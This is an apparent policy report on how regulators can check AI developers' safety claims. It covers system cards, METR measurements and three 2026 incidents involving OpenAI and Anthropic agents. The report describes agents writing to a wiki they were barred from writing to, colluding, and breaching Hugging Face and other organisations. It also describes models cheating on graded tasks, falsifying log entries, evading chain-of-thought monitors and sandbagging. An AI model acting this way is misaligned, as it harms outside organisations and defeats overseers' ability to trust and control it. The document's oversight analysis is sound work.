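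An outsider can reproduce very little of this. Researchers can put published biology questions to Opus 5.5, but its safeguards are meant to block the dangerous ones. They would have the same trouble comparing it with the earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, as the version available for general use. A proper check would require the test materials, versions of both models without those safeguards, and biologists who can judge whether a proposed experiment would work. With full transcripts, those biologists could at least tell whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge or because of how Anthropic set up the test.

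### The speed of research

Anthropic also watches for a model that speeds up AI research, since faster progress would leave less time to test each new model. It judges Opus 5.5 to be as capable at research as Mythos 5.1 or slightly more so, but still far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

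The word "attributable" is difficult to apply because the company has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose its measured rate of progress doubles over a year in which it also hires 40% more researchers and gives them 30% more computing power. If those effects simply multiply, they account for a factor of 1.82, and AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. If the new staff spent most of the year learning the job, AI's contribution is much larger. Reasonable people could use the same records and put AI's factor on either side of two. "Sustained" is also open to argument, because someone has to decide how many fast months are enough.

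Anthropic adds that external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates frontier models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access through a programming interface for 10 business days. One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. METR used this and other evidence to try to assess whether Opus 5.5 would now "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

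That is related to Anthropic's claim but not the same. METR says it did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. An official can treat the result as a competent second opinion on what the model can do, but it is not a second measurement of how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

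Anyone with access to the model could attempt the public version of the speedrun. To recompute the internal measures, an outsider would need months of records on experiments, code changes, computing use and staffing, as well as someone who knows which results mattered to interpret them. Better tests might reduce the dependence on such records, but thezvi complained in July that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was left "going on vibes". A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one.

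The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. If two successive reports place a model below the threshold, an official has to check that both use the same threshold.

### Misalignment

The card refers to the August report for its rating of misalignment risk. In that report, Anthropic argues through a chain of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from milder forms would probably be mitigated. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model, a review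 of how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment.

This layout lets a critical reader attack one claim and see what else depends on it. It also shows how much of the conclusion rests on judgement, because someone has to combine claims with labels such as "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely" into a single overall rating. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied on an assessment of "very low" alignment risk for Fable 5. By September the rating for Opus 5.5 was "low". In June, Anthropic had corrected a drafting error in the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the body. An official who had read only the original summary would have recorded the wrong rating. Without a probability or at least a definition for each label, it is hard to judge the size of that error.

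The August report also came out a month before Opus 5.5, and most of its misalignment argument concerns Mythos 5 and a model labelled "Model 2". An official would need to work out how much of the argument applies to Opus 5.5 and how much new evidence there is. The main new evidence is an automated behavioural audit, which tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any the company has tested and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries set for it. The audit now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

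The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that models recognise such tests more often than it believes, that they have stronger covert capabilities, and that relevant traits change suddenly as models grow. METR (2026) went further in a June evaluation of an OpenAI model, arguing that a later model with far fewer tendencies to misbehave might have learned to avoid detection. It found it reassuring that the current model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because the company would then probably notice something worse. By this reasoning, the model with the best audit score so far could be safer or just better at passing audits. The score is still useful, since a bad one would have been clear evidence of a problem, but it can't show on its own which explanation is right.

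Outside researchers could build similar scenarios and run them on the released model, but they could not check Anthropic's claims about its monitoring of internal use. That would require logs, details of the models' permissions inside the company, and data on how often the monitors miss something. An official given all of this would still need people who understand how a model might evade a monitor.

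### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

One way to look for misalignment is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that this method has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

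OpenAI judges that these results show what Astra could do under adversarial conditions, and it points to other tests in which the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That result is harder to interpret once monitoring has become less reliable, because fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or less visible misbehaviour. Monitors that examine the model's actions as well as its written reasoning reduce this ambiguity, because an action such as deleting a file is harder to conceal than a motive. An official would want to know how many of the flags came from each source.

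The overview's heading says only that monitorability "has decreased", but the full system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The overview also doesn't mention the model's architecture. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly and so let a model do more computing between one written word and the next. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other developers copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. To watch for this, a regulator would have to ask developers about architecture, which they tend to keep confidential.

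To check OpenAI's findings, an outsider would need Astra's unedited chain of thought, the monitors, and the prompts that told the model to evade them. The official should also keep dated copies of the report, because it can change after publication. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that six days after publication, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable. To reduce confusion, it also removed a chart that day comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded. Both edits probably made the card more accurate, but anyone who used it to make a decision before then relied on the earlier version.

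### One measurement with three values

Even an independent tester's result can mislead an official who doesn't know how the tester arrived at it. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on a single scoring choice.

The measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that a horizon of 11 hours therefore does not mean that the model can run for 11 hours.

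The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t)))

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. Results on long tasks strongly influence *h* because capable models start to fail on them, and a test suite has fewer long tasks than short ones.

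GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another case, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

An invented example shows why this matters. Take ten tasks that would each occupy a person for 16 hours, and suppose a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, and the horizon is below 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the tester throws out the four attempts, the model has solved three of the remaining six, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours on much less data. The actual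 results differed far more:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What an official who saw only this value might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and changes little |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do work that takes a person almost two weeks, well beyond its rivals |
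| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably | Capabilities have jumped abruptly, and the government may need to act at once |

METR got the value above 270 hours by extending the curve far past the longest tasks, which take about a day. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

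No scoring rule fixes this. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether users can rely on the model to do the work as instructed. But this rule can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also overstate ability, because cheating that METR misses still counts as success. Counting detected cheating as success credits the model with skills it may not have, although finding a hole in a test environment is itself a skill relevant to cyberattack risk.

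METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. An official who accepted the conclusion as independent would therefore be relying partly on the developer's own figures.

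METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. This may be the most useful finding for a regulator, though none of the three values shows it. The comparison still needs care, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To judge the cheating rate, an official would need the transcripts, the instructions and METR's rule for deciding what counted as cheating.

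### Studies of safety reports

Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. California's policy report cited an earlier edition. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the new edition changed some indicators and included several companies for the first time, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

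The index covers a company's openness in general. STREAM is a narrower tool, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It lists what a report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark, including what the test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's conclusion. An official without a biology degree could use it to find gaps in a report and ask about them. It would help much less with Anthropic's claims about research speed or misalignment, which are outside the standard's initial scope.

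Both tools measure whether information is present but can't establish that it is true. A report could satisfy every item in STREAM and still rely on a test that the model recognised as a test, or on answers graded by another model prone to the same errors.

### Confidentiality when the reader is a regulator

Developers withhold details from published reports mainly to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets and keep their systems secure. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are weaker when the reader is a regulator legally required to keep information confidential, such as the EU's AI Office.

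The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold details from a regulator than from the public. A published account of exactly where a model fails on a weapons task, or of a prompt that defeats its safeguards, could help an attacker, but sharing the same account with an official in confidence creates that danger only if it leaks. Protecting trade secrets is also a weaker reason, since a regulator doesn't build competing models. Secrets could still reach a rival, because officials change jobs and outside experts who advise a regulator may also work for a competitor, but conflict-of-interest agreements can reduce much of that risk.

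Security is the strongest of the three reasons for withholding information. A description of how a company protects its model's weights, or of what its monitors miss, would be valuable to a thief. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft, especially if a government office with poor computer security holds it. This is a reason to let officials read the most sensitive passages on the developer's premises, and perhaps to keep the finest details out of any document. It does not justify withholding test results or the reasoning behind a risk rating.

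Developers already show confidential material to outsiders. Anthropic gave METR, a small nonprofit, an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and information about internal incidents, under a non-disclosure agreement. Given these arrangements, a company would struggle to argue that no public authority can handle such material.

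METR's terms differed from a regulator's, though. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The law determines what a regulator may disclose and act on, and the company has no veto.

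That may make companies less forthcoming. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A company might describe such an event more guardedly to an authority that can fine it. METR sees value in trying out ways for third parties to evaluate models without the friction of formal oversight, and a regulator that insists on full disclosure from the start could receive less candid reports. Promising confidentiality will not remove companies' fear of enforcement.

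Confidential reports also have fewer readers. Commentators such as thezvi read published system cards within days and point out weak arguments at no cost to the government, but only the regulator's own staff and advisers can do this for a confidential report. A small office therefore benefits when companies publish as much as they safely can and mark where they have removed something, because its specialists can then spend their time on the parts nobody else can read.

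## Three incidents of 2026 reported to the European Commission

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' websites and computer systems in three incidents. OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board, and another group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the third incident, Anthropic's models breached three organisations. In each case, the developer gave the European Commission an account of the incident. A spokesperson referred to an incident report on DseWiki, while officials referred to briefings on the other two.

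*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to explain events like these: activity logs recording the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its actions; documentation of the system; and information about the tools the agent used. In severe cases, the investigator also needs access to the same version of the model to re-run the event. The causes may lie in how the developer built the system, in the task and its surroundings, or in the agent's mistakes in understanding or decision-making. The incident report should give the exact model version and redacted logs, and the developer should keep the complete logs for any investigator who asks.

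### DseWiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki that people had edited about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by a group of independent researchers, uses the site's public logs to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents used it. OpenAI had apparently given the agents timed research tasks on the web, with permission to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents found a way to write to the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Many of them benefited because OpenAI had set them questions that other agents had already answered.

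| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and deletes them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI first view the site |
| 22 June | The agents stop, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July |
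| 4 September | The researchers publish their study |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges a "wiki incident" |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI |

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the incident until late August, when two of the researchers went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. The moderator, who had the best view of the incident, had seen the activity on 2 June but took it for spam and had no way of knowing otherwise. According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day by late June while the agents created about 400, including backup copies meant to outlast the deletions.

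Published counts of the agents' activity vary because they measure different things. The study found about 18,000 posts across all the sites the agents used, and about 17,000 of these were edits to DseWiki. Some news reports attribute all 18,000 to DseWiki. Others give 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, probably from an earlier or narrower count of the same logs. The study found more than 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several. The logs may also be missing edits of 64 characters or fewer, which DseWiki does not guarantee to keep, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. An official would need OpenAI's own records to count the agents reliably.

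Public databases are a poor substitute for those records. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, dates the events to spring 2024, two years too early. Ezell and colleagues had pointed out that such databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and lack the logs needed to explain an incident's cause.

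The incident also extended beyond one wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours of the study's release, volunteers were finding more sites. Fortune (2026) described twelve, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, the agents' activity left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's report to the Commission covered any of these sites.

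### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

The evidence that OpenAI knew in June is circumstantial but strong. On 21 June, visitors from 13 IP addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI began reading the wiki in a pattern that looked human, and the agents stopped the next day. The researchers later linked 42 more addresses to OpenAI employees. No one can tell from the logs who the visitors were, what they concluded, or whether they told anyone responsible for dealing with regulators.

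OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August without mentioning the wiki. Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the company also left it out of a reply to Congress on 31 August, although one of the questions fairly clearly asked about such events. He calls this a cover-up. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and denied that its legal department had obstructed the researchers. In its statement of 5 September, as reported by Mynavi News, OpenAI called the wiki a new type of case in which misalignment had affected the real world. It said the industry had no clear standard for when, how and what to report about unexpected behaviour in training and testing, and promised to publish details of its own approach within weeks.

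OpenAI is partly right about the lack of a standard. The EU's Code of Practice sets one, but only for serious incidents, and it is doubtful that this was one. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain OpenAI's silence towards Congress if the question was as clear as Mowshowitz says.

Sydney Von Arx, one of the study's authors, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. If OpenAI became aware on 21 June, the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 26 June and its 15-day deadline for serious harm to property on 6 July, both before the attack began on 11 July. But OpenAI already had the facts and still went ahead with the tests that led to the attack. A report would therefore have helped only if someone outside the company had read it quickly and pressed for a change, which the Commission could not yet compel.

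### Whether DseWiki was a serious incident

The Act's definition requires one of four kinds of harm. Nobody has reported a death or an injury connected with the wiki. The wiki is a dormant hobby site, not critical infrastructure, and the damage was reversible, since the moderator finished repairing the site about five weeks after the agents stopped.

Harm to property is a more plausible ground. The agents filled someone else's website with thousands of pages, and a volunteer had to remove them by hand. The OECD's monitor classes the event as harm to property and the disruption of a virtual community. But the OECD's definition of an incident covers any harm to property or communities, while the Act requires *serious* harm to property or the environment and doesn't mention communities. Counting weeks of unpaid work on a site that hardly anyone used as "serious" harm would set a low bar. The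 case is somewhat stronger if the other affected sites count as part of the same incident, but the Code has no rule for adding up small harms.

A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights is the hardest ground for reporting to assess from outside. The researchers removed personal information from the data before publishing it, so the agents' posts evidently contained some. If the agents had exposed personal data in breach of EU data-protection law, OpenAI might have had to report the incident. To judge this, an official would have to know whose data it was, where the agents got it and whether it was already public.

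On the public facts, then, OpenAI probably did not owe the Commission a report, as the title of Hennis's article also suggests. Reports differ on whether the agents meant to hide their behaviour, which could affect how officials see the case. Business Today (2026), relaying Reuters, says the agents discussed ways to hide it, while Mynavi News says the posts showed no confirmed intent to conceal. The agents' reasoning would help settle this, but the researchers had only the posts. They say OpenAI's internal records would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives.

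OpenAI reported the incident anyway. CNA reports that on 7 September the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report but did not say when. If OpenAI filed in June or July, it promptly told the Commission about an incident it later omitted from its reply to Congress. If it filed after the study appeared on 4 September, the report came about two months after the longest deadline the Code would have allowed, assuming that any deadline applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Without the filing date, the public can't tell whether the EU's rules led OpenAI to report early or whether it reported in response to bad press.

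### The breach of Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the breach before OpenAI did.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts a large series of hacking tests, and agents begin using an unsanctioned message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
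| 19–20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |
| Late July | OpenAI briefs the Commission, then publishes its first account |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm the briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |
| Late August | The Commission sends its first requests for information |

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, a security alert flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to evaluations. They decided they did not need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded an internal server, and OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. Staff who treat strange behaviour as a normal side effect of testing will also tend not to report it. Even after the attack, OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents. Willison, a software developer who compared the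 two incidents' timelines, dates the discovery to 19 July, while OpenAI's August report gives 20 July.

The attack on Hugging Face was much more complex than the first public accounts suggested. In late July, after OpenAI had called the breach unprecedented, Soares described it as the work of a single agent powered by two OpenAI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's August report agreed with those numbers. The agents did run on two models, about 95% of them on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

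OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through a particular flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. According to the investigators, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another through a shared server inside OpenAI, and began to work together. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

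In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks and the shared server were causes in the agents' surroundings, and the belief about the scorer was an error of understanding. The developer can fix the server and the tasks fairly quickly. The causes within the model are less clear. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another, but METR could not investigate this. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model. A regulator would most need to understand the causes within the model, because later models could inherit them.

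### What access the outside investigators needed

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, conducted the investigation together. Redwood published the same findings, so its publication is not separate confirmation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

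The original plan was for one two-day visit. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The extra visits changed their understanding of the case. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE", a label that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a group project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

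The investigators also checked whether the records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for each author's transcript. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was small and obvious. A regulator could repeat this sampling check with little effort, and it would be a good first step with any large set of logs.

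Reading the logs was the harder problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to give them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, because the filters interfered with the analysis. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and tended to accept the attacking agents' own account of what they were doing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

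| What an investigator needs | The DseWiki researchers had | METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Public posts and page-view records, without the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, most with small gaps |
| System documentation and access | None from OpenAI | Interviews and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no ability to run the main model |
| Information about tools | What the posts revealed | Copied records from the shared server, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

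Companies using the Commission's incident template only have to describe the available material, so even a complete report would give an official information closer to the middle column than to the right-hand one. The AI Office could demand the logs and spare three people for a few weeks, but it would also need a large computing budget and ideally an analysis model from a company other than the one under investigation.

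METR's access came with conditions that a regulator should not accept. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the shared server, but verifying this was outside METR's remit. DseWiki's busiest weeks had ended four days before that period began. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, and whether the agents had attacked anyone else. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the investigation did not cover the end of the incident.

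OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was redacted, apart from what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that the risk of harsh treatment discouraging companies from inviting investigators again affected its judgement about drafting and redactions. It stands by its findings. They are by far the best public evidence on any of the three incidents, but they cover questions that OpenAI agreed to.

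### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Later reports on the EU's response mention only one Anthropic model, which understates how many were involved.

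Anthropic's disclosure came days after OpenAI's. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. The Anthropic breaches occurred in or after April. The company later conducted a retrospective review and therefore must have briefed the Commission by 30 July, the day it published.

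Routine monitoring had not revealed the April breach in the three months before the review. One likely reason is that a model is supposed to attack computers during a hacking test. A monitor that looks for hacking will therefore flag nearly every run, but ignoring hacking means missing an attack on a real target. To distinguish real targets from test machines, someone has to compare the address the model attacked with the list of machines that belong to the test. A monitor that reads only the model's words may not have that list.

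Sampling would not have found the breaches either. Suppose that ten of the 141,006 runs had involved a real organisation. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs would include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 10/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 7%

With five samples, the minimum in a Model Report, the chance would be about one in 2,800. Officials can't discover this kind of incident by reading examples, but they can ask whether and how a company has searched all its runs for contact with outside systems. That question is simple enough for a small office to ask every developer.

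The review also depended on old records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its usage policies. If the company had deleted its internal test logs on the same schedule, the logs of the April runs would have been gone by late July. The Code's five-year record-keeping rule could therefore matter more than its reporting deadlines, if it covers the full logs of tests in which nobody has yet noticed a problem.

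Anthropic deserves some credit for reviewing its old tests, because a company that never did so would have had nothing to disclose. But the public evidence comes from Anthropic's search of its own logs. An outsider would need the search method and a sample of the runs Anthropic cleared to judge whether three was the right number. An official judging whether the breaches caused serious harm to property would also need evidence from the three organisations and from whoever owned the 15 systems, and Anthropic may not have that evidence.

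### The Commission's response

The Commission said little in public at first. On 30 July, Soares quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as saying Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach "has been silence". The next day, officials revealed the private briefings and said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the briefings as voluntary.

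The early briefings gave officials time to ask questions before the news broke. But a briefing does not have to cover the nine items in the Code's incident report, and the company chooses what to include. Even a frank account from OpenAI in July would have been incomplete, because its investigation was still under way in August.

The first requests for information followed in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them to the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October and in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. She did not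 name any companies in Dublin.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the Commission was investigating over the Hugging Face breach and the breaches of the three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had sent the requests because it considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Constantin reports the same but had not verified it independently, so Euronews is the only source for the claim.

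Virkkunen's and Euronews's descriptions of the requests are compatible but differ in emphasis. Hers could refer to a general survey of how leading developers contain their models, with topics prompted by the summer's incidents, while Euronews describes an investigation of two companies. A survey would let a small office compare answers and identify any developer with unusually weak containment, but an investigation would need the detailed logs that METR received. The topics Virkkunen listed fit a survey better, although the individual requests may have gone further.

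If the office did find the documents insufficient, somebody there had read them closely enough to see what was missing, which is encouraging for a unit of about 36 people. It is much less clear what the documents lacked. An official needs no special expertise to notice that a document gives no model version or cause, but can't easily notice that a set of transcripts leaves out a quarter of the agents. The finding also has limited legal effect. The office's power to test a model because of insufficient answers applies only to answers to a formal request, and these documents were voluntary.

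The office also sent the requests before the DseWiki study appeared on 4 September, so it could have asked OpenAI about the wiki only if it already knew about it. Euronews links the requests to the other two incidents. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI reported the wiki late, since the office might have known about it and decided that the other cases were more urgent.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

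Constantin reports that lawyers who spoke about the case argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. On their reading, the Act never covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to examine dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without treating each experiment as a regulated product.

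The same provision says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents' actions arguably qualify as such testing because they affected real websites and companies. The Act defines it as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition fits the DseWiki incident better than the Hugging Face one, because OpenAI deliberately sent the wiki agents onto the live internet to do research, whereas it ran the hacking tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A developer could argue that an accidental escape doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. If that is right, the law would treat a planned test on the open web more strictly than a failure of containment, which is an odd result for a safety law.

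The Commission has a stronger argument where the model was already on the market. METR describes GPT-5.6 Sol as publicly deployed, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market before the tests began on 7 or 8 July, the exclusion for work "prior to" release would not obviously apply to those agents. The same question arises for each model in Anthropic's breaches, because a model could have been in testing in April and on the market by July. To settle it, an incident report would have to give the model's name, its exact version and the date of each run, which is close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend.

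The Commission could also avoid the exemption by using Article 55, which requires OpenAI and Anthropic to protect the systemic-risk models they sell in the EU and the hardware that holds them. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure. The Commission could therefore ask whether an unreleased model had endangered the security of released ones, without claiming authority over the unreleased model. Its questions about security and containment are consistent with this approach, but it has not publicly explained its legal reasoning.

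The argument works only if the systems were connected. If a developer kept its research models on entirely separate hardware, an escape could harm outsiders without threatening any product on the market. The Commission would then have to rely on the exception for real-world testing, or accept that the developer could lawfully leave the incident unreported.

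## Australia: an incident reported late where no duty existed

No Australian law required AI developers to report incidents in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government anyway, 83 days later. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify. OpenAI therefore had to decide for itself whom to tell, when, and how much it needed to know before reporting.

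### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

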